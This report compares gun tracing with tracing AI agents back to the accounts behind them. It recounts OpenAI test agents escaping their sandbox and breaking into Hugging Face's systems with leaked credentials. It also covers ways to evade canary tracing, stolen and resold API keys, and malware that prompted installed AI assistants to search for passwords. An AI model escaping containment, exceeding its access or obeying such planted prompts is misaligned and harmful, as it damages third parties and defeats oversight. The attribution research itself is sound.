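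ATF treats a time-to-crime of less than three years as a possible sign of trafficking because it reasons that someone who buys a gun for ordinary purposes is unlikely to part with it so soon. But we would also expect a short time if the buyer committed the crime. ATF found that, of the traced guns police recovered between 2017 and 2021, 44% of those still with the buyer had been sold less than a year earlier, compared with 22% of those that had passed to someone else. About a fifth of all the traced guns recovered within a year of sale were still with the buyer.

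Time-to-crime also depends on which sale ATF finds. Suppose a dealer sold a pistol in 2010, a pawnbroker resold it in 2022 and police recovered it in 2023. The time-to-crime is about 13 years if ATF finds only the first sale, but about one year if it finds the second. Among guns that ATF traced through its resale programme, 65% had a time-to-crime under three years, compared with 44% of other guns. Part of the difference may come from measuring time from a later sale.

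Police recovered only 9% of the guns traced between 2017 and 2021 within three months of sale, so nearly all traces would fail if dealers discarded their records as quickly as AI providers discard their logs. People investigating AI misuse can work with records that go back much less far, because the logs record the misuse itself, but someone has to discover the misuse before the provider deletes the logs.

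### What the age of crime guns suggests about theft

ATF compares the ages of crime guns with the ages of guns in general to try to learn whether criminals mostly steal their guns or get them through people who buy from dealers. A burglar usually takes whatever gun is in the house, without knowing when the owner bought it, so if most crime guns were stolen, they should be about as old as other guns. If they are much newer, many of them probably reached criminals in another way soon after the sale, such as through a straw purchase.

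ATF took the guns that police recovered in 2023 and worked out what share of them dealers had last sold in each year from 2003 to 2022. It then compared this with each year's share of all gun sales over the same two decades. For each year of sale, we can calculate a ratio:

R = share of traced guns / share of all guns sold

If criminals got their guns by random theft, R should be about 1 for every year. A selection of years gives this result:

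| Year of last known sale | Share of all guns sold | Share of traced guns | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.7% | 22.0% | 3.3 |
| 2021 | 7.6% | 16.4% | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 8.7% | 15.5% | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 5.3% | 9.9% | 1.9 |
| 2018 | 5.3% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| 2013 | 6.1% | 2.5% | 0.4 |

Guns sold in 2022 were 3.3 times as common among the traced guns as they would be if those guns had been stolen at random. ATF describes this as overrepresentation "by almost 328%", but 3.3 times as many is about 230% more. ATF concludes that diversion by means other than theft is a prominent source of crime guns.

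The ratio divides by each year's sales, so it already allows for the unusual number of guns Americans bought in 2020 and 2021, which could otherwise make crime guns look newer. Dealers sold 30% more guns in 2020 than in 2022, yet guns sold in 2022 were 42% more common among those traced. A gun sold in 2022 was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to be traced as one sold in 2020.

The surge in sales, however, seems to explain much of the fall in time-to-crime up to 2021. Average annual sales in 2020 and 2021 were about 55% higher than in the previous two years. If each new gun had been as likely to be traced as before, and the number of older crime guns had stayed the same, the share of traced guns less than a year from sale would have risen from 20% in 2019 to about 28% in 2021. It rose to 32%, so extra sales could account for more than half of the increase. By 2023 the guns from the surge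 were older, and the share was back to 20%.

Some older guns are no longer in circulation because police have seized them or because they have broken or gone abroad. This might also make older guns less common in traces, but guns last too long for it to explain the difference between those sold in 2020 and 2022. Nearly half of the 2020 guns would have had to disappear within about two years.

The possibility that thieves don't steal at random is harder to dismiss. Pistols make up 74% of traced guns, whereas the sales figures also include hunting rifles and shotguns. If thieves prefer pistols, and pistols' share of sales has grown, stolen guns would be newer on average than guns in general. Repeating ATF's comparison for pistols alone would help settle this.

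Some recently sold guns were also never diverted, because the buyer committed the crime. But if we leave out guns that police found with the buyer, the share of traced guns recovered within a year of sale falls only from 25% to 22% for 2017 to 2021.

A more general problem is that police choose which guns to trace. ATF warns that these guns aren't a random sample of guns used in crime. If an officer is more likely to request a trace on a modern pistol than on a rusty shotgun, crime guns will look newer than they are. Failed traces probably skew the results in the same direction, since ATF has more trouble tracing older guns. Where police trace every gun they recover, ATF considers the data representative of the guns offenders use, so it would be worth checking whether the same pattern appears in those places.

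The term "crime gun" is also broad. Only about 13% of the guns that ATF traced between 2019 and 2023 were connected with homicides or other violent crimes. Many of the rest came from cases such as illegal possession. The overall figures therefore can't show whether murderers get their guns in the same ways as people caught carrying one illegally.

Even with these problems, a ratio of 3.3 is large, and only a lot of selection could produce it if theft were the main source. The evidence that many guns reach criminals soon after sale therefore seems fairly strong. We can't infer from it what fraction of crime guns were stolen, because thieves take some new guns and police don't find some straw-purchased guns for many years.

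### Patterns among buyers and dealers

Investigators can expose a trafficking operation by combining many traces, each of which identifies one buyer. In 2023, a gun dealer in Atlanta became suspicious of young men paying cash for military-style weapons in bulk. Investigators traced about 116 guns in the case. According to ATF, the traces led them to other dealers selling the same kinds of weapons, to more straw purchasers, and eventually to an organisation smuggling guns to Mexican cartels. Its leader was running it from a Georgia state prison. Prosecutors charged nine people.

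This kind of analysis often starts with bulk sales. In 2023, nearly 10% of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer had been part of a reported multiple sale, up from 8% in 2017. Between 2017 and 2021, police recovered 58% of these guns within three years of sale, compared with 45% of other traced guns.

Investigators can look for patterns among dealers in the same way. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* emphasises that the vast majority of trafficked guns begin in a licensed dealer's stock. This is true almost by definition, because factory-made guns normally reach the public through licensed sellers. It doesn't show whether the dealers did anything wrong, or whether a few of them account for most of the trafficked guns.

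Traced guns are not spread evenly across types of seller. From 2017 to 2023, ordinary dealers sold 69% of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer, pawnbrokers sold 23% and licensed manufacturers, which may also sell to the public, sold 7%. Yet pawnbrokers held only about 8% of the licences across these three groups in fiscal 2025. They may attract riskier customers or sell more guns per shop. These figures don't show how much individual shops differ, and outsiders would struggle to find out because Congress has limited access to trace data to law enforcement since 2003.

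ATF's rule about used guns applies to dealers with at least 25 traced guns that police recovered within three years of sale. In 2023 there were about 202,000 such guns, or two or three for each licensed seller, so a dealer at the threshold has about ten times the average.

A shop can reach the threshold of 25 traces just by selling a lot of guns. Dealers sold about 54 million guns from 2020 to 2022, so roughly one in 270 of them was traced in 2023. At that rate, a shop that sold 2,250 guns a year would reach the threshold even if its customers were no more likely than other shops' customers to be involved in crime. A shop that sold 500 a year would expect only five or six traces, so 25 would be very hard to explain by chance.

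A dealer's location also affects how many traces it gets. Police recovered 35% of traced guns within ten miles of the shop that sold them, according to ATF, so an honest dealer in a violent area will probably have more traces than an equally honest one elsewhere. A high count is a good reason to inspect a dealer, but inspectors still have to find out whether the dealer ignored obvious straw purchases or just has many customers nearby.

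A regulator could look for similar patterns among companies that host AI models or resell access to them. If one small company's accounts kept appearing in fraud cases, its identity checks might be too weak. The regulator would need a way to collect cases from many victims and police forces, as ATF does with trace requests. It would also need to know how much each company's customers use AI, or it would mostly identify the largest companies.

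## Tracing an AI agent to an account

When an AI agent harms someone, the victim cannot see which account is behind it, and the provider, which can see the account, does not see the harm. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap.

Suppose a fraudster runs a romance scam with an agent built on a hosted model. The fraudster's own software sends and receives the messages, and calls the provider's model only to decide what to write. The provider may have a full record of the fraud and never look at it, because its staff don't know which of the many conversations to check.

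Investigators can sometimes trace an agent to an account by hand, combining a platform's records with server logs and payments and using legal orders to get more data. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but argue that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. They draw an analogy with cyber defence, where the US standards agency NIST processed nearly 42,000 reports of software vulnerabilities in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew. The analogy makes their worry plausible, but it doesn't show how many agent incidents go untraced.

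### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found each other

The Hugging Face intrusion began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models began breaking out of their isolated test environment on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems.

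Hugging Face used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. (Hosted models blocked some of this work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model.) But the company still couldn't tell whose agents had carried out the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it did not even know whether the attacker had used a hosted or an open-weight model.

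Following the network traffic could easily have led to the wrong people. One agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, then attacked Hugging Face from it. Others passed data through public paste sites and screenshot services.

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own AI. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network, but staff did not at first see a connection with Hugging Face. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and was not part of the Hugging Face attack.

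While investigating, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had been storing files in someone else's account on an outside service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

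The two companies therefore made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, and partly by luck. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI sooner if somebody had recognised the hostname. A provider can also have all the evidence it needs and not realise what it means. OpenAI had an earlier chance to make the connection on 27 June, when its monitoring flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

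This case was easier because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, and it had every reason to cooperate once it understood what had happened. If a customer had run the agents, OpenAI would still have had to identify the customer.

### Identifiers that agents carry

Researchers had already proposed identifiers for AI agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, to link each action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues thought the case for identifiers was strongest where systems make financial transactions or contact real people. Chan and colleagues noted in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that some existing tools already partly serve this purpose. For example, a login token can help attribute an agent's actions on a digital service, although an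 internet address may not identify a single agent.

Companies have since built working versions using digital signatures. The company behind an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing web requests, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses parts of the same standard to verify signed agents. The website learns from the signature which company to ask, and that company can find the account in its logs.

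A credential can also record what an agent has permission to do. If you ask an agent to book a flight, it could log in as you, but then the airline may not be able to tell the two of you apart. It could instead present a credential showing that it is an agent, that it acts for you, and how much you have allowed it to spend.

Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre began a project on how agents should prove their identity and permissions. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, take the project as a sign that authoritative US standards are coming. A Chinese standards committee has started work on national identity codes for agents. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents, including "traceable identity". Under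 this principle, every agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials should expire and cover only specified permissions, and the agent should not be able to pass them on.

Short-lived agents are hard to fit into such a scheme. One agent may start dozens of others that each do a small job and disappear, so giving them all permanent credentials isn't practical. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that agents at different companies can hand each other tasks and access to computer systems without a verifiable record of who is accountable. After several handovers, the name of the person who started the work could be missing.

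The bigger problem is that a malicious operator can leave the identifier out. An agent can use an ordinary web browser and look much like a human visitor. A missing identifier is therefore harder to spot than a missing number plate on a car, because a website that wants to turn away unsigned agents must first distinguish them from people. The website could demand identification from everybody, but that would place a heavy burden on human visitors to catch a few agents.

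Offenders can also use credentials that belong to someone else. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models also got into four accounts on other services with credentials that people had accidentally exposed. An investigator who relied on those credentials would have reached innocent people. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. This makes stolen credentials less useful but doesn't address agents that carry no credentials.

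Identifiers will therefore probably help most when an honest operator's agent goes wrong, because the operator has no reason to leave the identifier out and would probably want to know about the problem.

### Planting a signal in what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that needs no cooperation from the operator and no registration beforehand. It uses a canary, a distinctive signal placed in material that the agent will read. To act on the material, the agent normally has to pass it to the model, so the signal ends up in the provider's log beside the operator's account. The procedure goes like this:

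1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authorised body secretly chooses one or more canaries and puts them where the agent will read them. In the romance scam, an officer could take over the victim's side of the conversation and mention an invented reference code.
3. It notes when the agent read the message and sets a short time window around that moment, to allow for delays and inaccurate clocks.
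4. It sends the canaries and the time window to every participating provider.
5. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks any that contain enough of the canaries.
6. The provider reviews the matches. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account or give the details to investigators through the proper legal process.

Scam agents are fairly easy to reach because they answer messages. A hacking agent chooses its own targets, so investigators have to predict where it will go next, plant a marked file there and set an alert for when the agent opens it. If they guess wrong, the trace fails but doesn't point to the wrong account.

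An investigator may not need to plant a string for the agent to read. Chocron and colleagues say that any string the agent has read will work if it is long enough and no other session in the window contains it. The credentials that connected OpenAI with Hugging Face happened to work in a similar way, because the same rare strings turned up in both investigations. If Hugging Face had been able to send those strings to all the main providers when it disclosed the attack, OpenAI might have found the match four days earlier, but only by searching the records of its own tests as well as its customers' accounts.

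### Exact strings and patterns of meaning

The invented reference code is a lexical canary, which the provider finds by searching for its exact characters. If the code is random and long enough, a false match is practically impossible. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, the search found every reference code they planted in a conversation and every random identifier they planted for a hacking agent that didn't filter what it read.

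A lexical canary can fail if something changes the text before it reaches the model. An agent on a phone call may mishear the code, and one that browses the web may summarise a page and leave the code out. The hiding place also affects whether the code gets through. When the researchers put a filter in front of their hacking agent to remove anything resembling a tracking code, codes in filenames still reached the model 90% of the time, compared with 28% for those in hidden form fields.

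An operator who knows about canaries can easily defeat lexical ones by having another AI model paraphrase everything before it reaches the agent's main model. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are patterns of meaning, style or structure that should survive a paraphrase. Their list for conversations contains 30 patterns, such as inserting Latin phrases, citing very precise numbers, and carrying one analogy through a whole explanation. A small classifier checks the provider's logs for these patterns.

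A single pattern, such as the use of Latin phrases, can't identify an account because many innocent people share it. Investigators instead plant a secret combination of k patterns from a list of n, and the provider reports a match if it finds at least m of those k. Choosing five patterns from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible combinations.

The researchers assume that the operator knows the whole list but not the combination. Suppose the operator decides to remove s of the n patterns from everything the agent reads. To escape, the operator must happen to remove at least k − m + 1 of the planted ones. The probability of this is:

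P(escape) = Σ C(s, i) × C(n − s, k − i) / C(n, k)

The sum runs from i = k − m + 1 up to k or s, whichever is smaller, and C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. An operator who removes 15 of 30 patterns escapes half the time if investigators plant five of the 30 and the provider requires three, but only 21% of the time if they plant nine and the provider requires four. Both figures assume that the classifier finds every remaining pattern and that none occurs by chance. The operator would have to remove 27 of the 30 patterns to be certain of escaping in the second case.

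Removing that many patterns should also make the agent perform worse. The patterns are chosen because they carry information the agent needs, so removing them leaves it with less information about what the victim said or what a web page is for.

### How well semantic canaries work

The researchers tested semantic canaries in conversations, web pages and hacking attempts. They used a small language model to write 200,000 conversations of twelve messages each. They planted canaries in 10,000 real web pages and compared these with about 200,000 unmarked pages. They also built an agent and had it try to break into 15 websites made for the test.

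They also simulated two kinds of evasion. In the first, an AI model rephrases everything the agent reads without knowing the list of patterns. In the second, it knows the list and replaces each pattern it finds with a different one. With five canaries planted, the results were:

| Setting | Canaries required | Found with no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted replacement | Unmarked sessions or pages wrongly matched |
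|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Ordinary rephrasing makes little difference to the method except in conversations, where targeted replacement nearly defeats it. A web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text, so a rewrite tends to miss some of the evidence. A chat message has far fewer places for a pattern to survive. This makes the method less useful for tracing scams, which are mostly conversations.

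Planting more canaries helps somewhat. With nine in a conversation and four required for a match, the provider found 99.4% of conversations when nobody interfered and 47% after targeted replacement. The rewriting also roughly doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent that loses a quarter of the names its victim mentions will be less convincing, though perhaps still convincing enough to make money.

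The evidence that evasion harms hacking agents is weaker. With seven canaries planted, targeted replacement cut the agent's success rate from 31% to 9%. But with five, the success rate rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. The researchers attribute this to the small number of sessions (28). Evasion may well make the agent less effective, but these tests don't measure the effect precisely.

An operator could also have the agent drop any conversation that contains too many patterns from the list. Because the operator doesn't know which patterns were planted, the agent would drop many unmarked conversations too. In a stricter test, with nine canaries planted and six required, it would have had to drop 84% of unmarked conversations. That would make a customer-service agent useless, but a spammer who can contact new victims for almost nothing might accept this.

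Some of the results may be too optimistic. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers didn't test the method on a real provider's logs.

### False matches and the cost of searching

Searching a large provider's logs raises the same difficulty as searching Maryland's cartridge-case database. If 100,000 conversations were active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would give about 1,500 false matches along with the right one. The stricter test's rate of 0.2% would still give 200, and the provider would find the right conversation 79% of the time.

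Investigators could shorten the list by repeating the procedure with a new combination of canaries each time. If the errors in each round were independent, three rounds with a 1.5% false-match rate would leave an average of less than one false match among the 100,000, and would keep the right conversation about 90% of the time. The errors probably aren't fully independent, because someone who naturally writes in an elaborate style could match repeatedly. Even so, repeating the search seems a more promising way to identify a scammer than relying on one round. After a match, the provider should investigate what the account was doing before suspending it.

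Searching for exact strings seems to take little computing time. Chocron and colleagues timed searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. The provider has to search only the sessions in the window, so the total size of its logs doesn't matter much. If the same trend continued, searching a million sessions would take about 77 times as long as the largest test. The researchers didn't publish similar timings for semantic canaries, which require the provider to run a classifier on every session in the window.

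The protocol also works only if the operator uses a hosted model and the model's provider still has the content of its logs and agrees to take part. Unlike the markings on a gun, a canary doesn't show which company to ask first, so investigators have to ask them all. If the agent left a signature or a watermark, that could narrow the choice.

### From an account to a group or a person

A matching log can reveal much more than a gun trace, because it records the harmful act itself and not just an earlier sale. It may also contain the operator's instructions, which could help establish intent. If an agent harassed customers, they would see the same messages whether or not its operator had ordered the harassment, but the log would probably be quite different.

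Providers have published reports of misuse they detected themselves, where the investigation can start from the account instead of the victim. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets that had relied on Claude Code, its programming agent. Chocron and colleagues describe the culprit as a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group. This goes further than identifying an account, but it doesn't name a person, and the attribution is only suspected. Investigators can use a log to see what an account's user did, but the log is unlikely to prove that a government was paying for it.

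Chocron and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by the security company Gambit about intrusions into Mexican government bodies. Gambit attributes the attacks to a single operator, who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Neither provider's logs would have contained the whole operation, so an investigator with only one company's logs could have underestimated it.

Both cases suggest that serious offenders still use hosted models, even though the provider records what they do. They can't show how often providers trace misuse, because a company can report only the misuse it has noticed, and it may give a customer's name to the police without publishing it.

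## From the recorded holder to the actual user

Gun traces most often fail to get from the buyer named in the records to the person who used the gun. Police find the recorded buyer in possession of only about one in ten of the guns they submit for tracing. For the rest, how much the buyer's name helps depends on how the gun changed hands. Someone who bought a pistol for a friend can name the friend, but a burglary victim may not know who took it.

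### What trafficking investigations found

ATF agents completed a questionnaire on 9,708 closed gun trafficking investigations that began between 2017 and 2021. They could identify how the guns reached the illegal market in 8,373 of those investigations. The table combines case counts from ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* with gun counts from its *Type and Volume of Firearms Trafficked*.

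| Channel | Investigations | Share of investigations | Guns | Share of guns | Guns per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealing by private sellers | 3,404 | 40.7% | 68,388 | 54% | 20 |
| Straw purchases | 3,305 | 39.5% | 37,749 | 30% | 11 |
| Theft from licensed dealers | 1,452 | 17.3% | 20,202 | 16% | 14 |
| Theft from private owners | 664 | 7.9% | 9,319 | 7% | 14 |
| Online marketplaces | 298 | 3.6% | 13,983 | 11% | 47 |
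| Gun shows, flea markets and auctions | 250 | 3.0% | 14,775 | 12% | 59 |
| Trafficking by licensed dealers | 136 | 1.6% | 7,795 | 6% | 57 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can involve several channels, and ATF counts the case's guns under each. The gun figures leave out one investigation into 103,111 items, nearly all of them silencer parts. The gun figures are also rough because about three-quarters of the guns are agents' estimates of guns that traffickers had moved before anyone recovered them.

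In a straw purchase, the sale form correctly names the buyer but not the person the gun is for. The buyer needs a record clean enough to pass the background check. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* reports that 37% of traffickers with known backgrounds had no known criminal activity. Women made up only 16% of traffickers, but 72% of those women were straw purchasers.

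A trace is most useful when the person it identifies took part in the crime and knows who received the gun. Everytown describes a case in which six people went to prison after a group moved more than 60 guns from Mississippi to the Chicago area in 2022. One member of the group had bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from the same shop in five transactions.

Unlicensed dealing is harder to trace. Federal law lets private owners sell guns without a licence or a background check as long as they aren't running a business. Unlicensed dealers break this law by selling guns as a business. The recorded buyer may be an honest owner who sold the gun through an online advert and remembers little about the man who collected it. ATF's *Summary and Conclusions* argues that unregulated private sales move a significant volume of guns to people who may not legally have them. That seems right, given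 that about 60% of the end users agents identified had a felony conviction.

Straw purchases involve an illegal sale from a licensed dealer, but unlicensed dealing doesn't have to, since an unlicensed dealer can stock up from private owners. Everytown's claim that both involve such sales is therefore too strong. Second-hand guns appeared in 40% of the investigations in which agents knew the kind of gun involved.

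Licensed dealers who traffic guns themselves are rare in these cases, but each one traffics many guns. Outside the trafficking data, *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) found that 10% of the state's dealers had sold 95% of the crime guns with a sale on record. Most of that concentration is due to those dealers' higher sales. After the researchers adjusted for sales, about 12.5% of dealers accounted for close to 25% of the crime guns, still about twice their share.

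Even after a full investigation, federal agents often fail to identify the user of a trafficked gun. They identified at least one end user in about 45% of cases, and 9,578 end users in total, or roughly one for every 13 trafficked guns.

### Why investigated cases are not a sample

ATF investigates thefts from gun dealers and shipping companies, while state and local police handle thefts from private owners. Federal law requires dealers, but not private owners, to report thefts to ATF. The 7.9% figure for private theft is therefore very weak evidence of how many crime guns burglars supply.

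The way cases begin also skews the figures. Units that combine gun traces with ballistic evidence referred 13% of the investigations opened in 2017 and 33% of those opened in 2021. These units are good at detecting someone who repeatedly buys guns that turn up at crime scenes, but they will almost never detect a man who lends his cousin a pistol. The questionnaire's list of channels also had no category for loans.

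These selection problems make it easy to misread the data. Everytown reports that trafficked guns turn up in shootings more than twice as often as other crime guns, because 15% of trafficking investigations involved a gun used in a shooting, compared with 6% of all traced guns. But the first figure counts investigations and the second counts guns. The median investigation involved four guns. If each had an independent 6% chance of a link to a shooting, about 22% of such investigations would include at least one, so 15% is not high at all. (Agents would have missed some shootings, since police never recovered most of the guns.)

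A fairer comparison from ATF covers crime guns that had travelled up the East Coast from states such as Georgia and Virginia. Police linked 12% of them to a shooting, about double the national rate. Part of the difference may be because police where the guns were recovered enter more ballistic evidence, which ATF acknowledges affects the count.

### What prisoners say about their guns

Another approach is to ask the people who had the guns. In 2016, interviewers for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, questioned 24,848 state and federal prisoners. About a fifth had carried or possessed a gun during their offence. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, give their answers about where it came from:

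| Source | Share of prisoners who had a gun |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43.2% |
| Friend, relative or other individual | 25.3% |
| Shop, pawnbroker, flea market or gun show | 10.1% |
| Theft by the prisoner | 6.4% |
| Other, including guns found at the scene | 17.4% |

Only 6.9% had bought the gun from a licensed dealer in their own name. That is close to the one gun in ten that police find with the recorded buyer, although the two figures measure different groups. Gun shows, which come up often in political arguments about private sales, supplied 0.8%.

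The share of armed offenders who got their gun at retail varies a lot by crime. Among prisoners serving time for homicide, 43.5% had a gun and 5.9% had one from a retail source, so roughly one in seven of those with a gun had bought or traded for it at retail. Among robbers with a gun, it was about one in 25. Sales records should therefore lead to the offender more often in murders than in robberies.

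For *Sources of Guns to Dangerous People*, Cook, Parker and Pollack (2015) interviewed 99 inmates of Chicago's Cook County Jail in 2013, most of whom had long criminal records. The inmates had bought or traded for about 60% of their guns, usually with someone they knew. They also shared guns and held them for other people. *Observations on Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, 2015) reports that only 3% of the inmates' guns came from a shop, compared with 60% for the American public.

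The sheriff picked these inmates for their involvement with guns and gangs, so they don't represent all offenders. But a later survey of 221 Chicago residents in Illinois prisons had similar results. Cook, Pollack and White (2019), in *Key Findings*, report that 48% got their gun through a purchase or trade, 14% as a gift, 6% by sharing and 6% by theft. The rest gave other answers.

Sharing is a particular problem for any registry. Several members of a group may use one gun in the same month, so even a perfect record of ownership would leave police with only a list of people to question. *Not an 'iron pipeline', but many capillaries*, by Chesnut, Barragan and colleagues, draws on interviews with inmates in Los Angeles and describes a market made of many small transactions.

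Prisoners may lie, and someone who stole a gun has a reason not to admit to a second crime. About a tenth of the state prisoners who had a gun gave no usable answer about where they got it. The surveys also leave out offenders the police never caught.

### Why the sources seem to disagree about theft

Nearly every factory-made gun is first sold legally, and *Whose guns are stolen?* estimates that thieves take 200,000 to 500,000 guns a year in the United States. Yet prisoners rarely say they bought their guns in a shop or stole them.

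These findings are compatible because they describe different moments in a gun's history. Suppose a man buys a pistol from a dealer in 2012. A burglar takes it in 2019 and sells it to a fence, who sells it to a robber in 2020. ATF's trace leads to the 2012 sale, a police theft report may record the burglary, and the robber truthfully tells an interviewer that he bought the gun on the street. Alper and Glaze's definition of the underground market includes markets for stolen goods, so an unknown part of their 43% is stolen guns.

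The guns of Chicago gang members seem to have histories like this. Cook reports that the guns' median age was 11.6 years, and only 10% were less than two years old. But offenders typically had a gun for only a few months before using it, so the person named on the dealer's form may be several owners back.

Laqueur and colleagues found that owners had reported the theft of about 8% of the crime guns recovered in California. The true share of stolen guns must be higher, because some owners don't report thefts and the state's records miss guns stolen elsewhere. If owners reported only half of all thefts, the share would be about 16%, which is more than the prison survey suggests but still a minority. The ages of crime guns also suggest that much of the supply reaches criminals without a theft.

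Legal records of a gun also end when it is stolen. Only 1.3% of the guns reported stolen in California appeared in a later recorded sale. Police recovered just 15% over the twelve years of the study, usually within a year of the theft.

### Where private sales must go on record

The obvious remedy is to record every transfer. California requires nearly all gun transfers, including private sales, gifts and loans, to go through a licensed dealer, and the state keeps the records. Laqueur and colleagues linked these records to 381,213 guns that police recovered between 2010 and 2021.

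California had a sale on file for only 40–43% of the handguns recovered each year up to 2019, and by 2021 the share had fallen to 28%. The state's handgun records start in 1996, so older sales are missing. More guns are also coming from other states, which supplied 15% of California's traced crime guns in 2010 and 29% in 2021. Some of the other handguns without a recorded sale are homemade.

Recording later transfers only slightly shortens the gap between the last record and the crime. The median time-to-crime for handguns fell from 14.9 years to 12.8 when measured from the last recorded transfer instead of the first. The last recorded owner may have had the gun all that time or sold it illegally the next day. The data don't identify the possessor consistently enough to tell.

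Many people also seem to ignore these laws. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia require background checks for most private handgun sales, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. If sellers complied, the number of checks should rise noticeably. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* cites surveys in which Americans got 28–43% of their guns from sources other than licensed dealers. If 30 of every 100 transfers were private, checking them too would raise the number of checks from 70 to 100, a 43% increase. The increase would be smaller where the law exempts gifts within a family.

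Researchers looked for that rise by comparing each state with a weighted mix of other states that followed the same trend before the law. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports an increase in checks in Delaware and Oregon but no effect in Washington or Colorado. The researchers suggest that low compliance or weak enforcement explains the lack of effect. In Washington, gun owners held an "I will not comply" rally in the state capital. A law that only careful owners follow will mostly improve the records of guns that were unlikely to reach criminals.

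### Stolen keys and resold access

AI accounts change hands too. A customer's software usually identifies itself to a provider with an access key, a secret string of characters sent with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the account, and the provider will log that use under the customer's name.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes one such case. A group the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials that had leaked onto public websites, used them to get into hosted AI services, and resold the access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. The account records led to the customers whose credentials had leaked, two steps away from the buyers who made the images.

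Microsoft used a lawsuit to trace the group behind the stolen accounts. After a court let it seize a website the group relied on, members began blaming one another, and the company eventually named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Resellers leave more evidence than a thief who uses a stolen key alone, because they need a shop front, customers and a way to take payment. The lone thief makes no payment to trace, so investigators have only the network addresses behind the requests, which may lead to another hacked computer.

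Some reselling is legal. Many companies build a product on someone else's model and send all their customers' requests through one account. The provider sees the company's name, as ATF sees a wholesaler's, and needs the company's records to trace a request to a particular customer. If the company has kept a separate identifier for each customer, checking its records adds one step to the trace. If it hasn't, the trace ends there unless its payment records help identify the customer.

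### Accounts in false names

Anthropic disclosed the largest documented case of false accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

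Such accounts are hard to spot individually. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could produce through honest use. Anthropic found the pattern by looking at many accounts together, much as investigators find a trafficker by combining traces.

Anthropic still attributed the activity, even though the names on the accounts were worthless. It used network addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other companies, and says it traced some accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because Anthropic was accusing its competitors and did not publish the underlying records. But the method is plausible, because an account opened under a false name keeps producing evidence for as long as someone uses it. When someone buys a gun under a false name, police have little more than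 the shop's camera footage.

### Hijacked agents

An attacker can also take control of an agent that belongs to someone else. In August 2025, attackers inserted malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for building software. The code checked for AI assistants already installed on victims' computers and prompted them to search for passwords and keys. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen credentials. The assistants' providers would have seen the searches coming from the victims' accounts.

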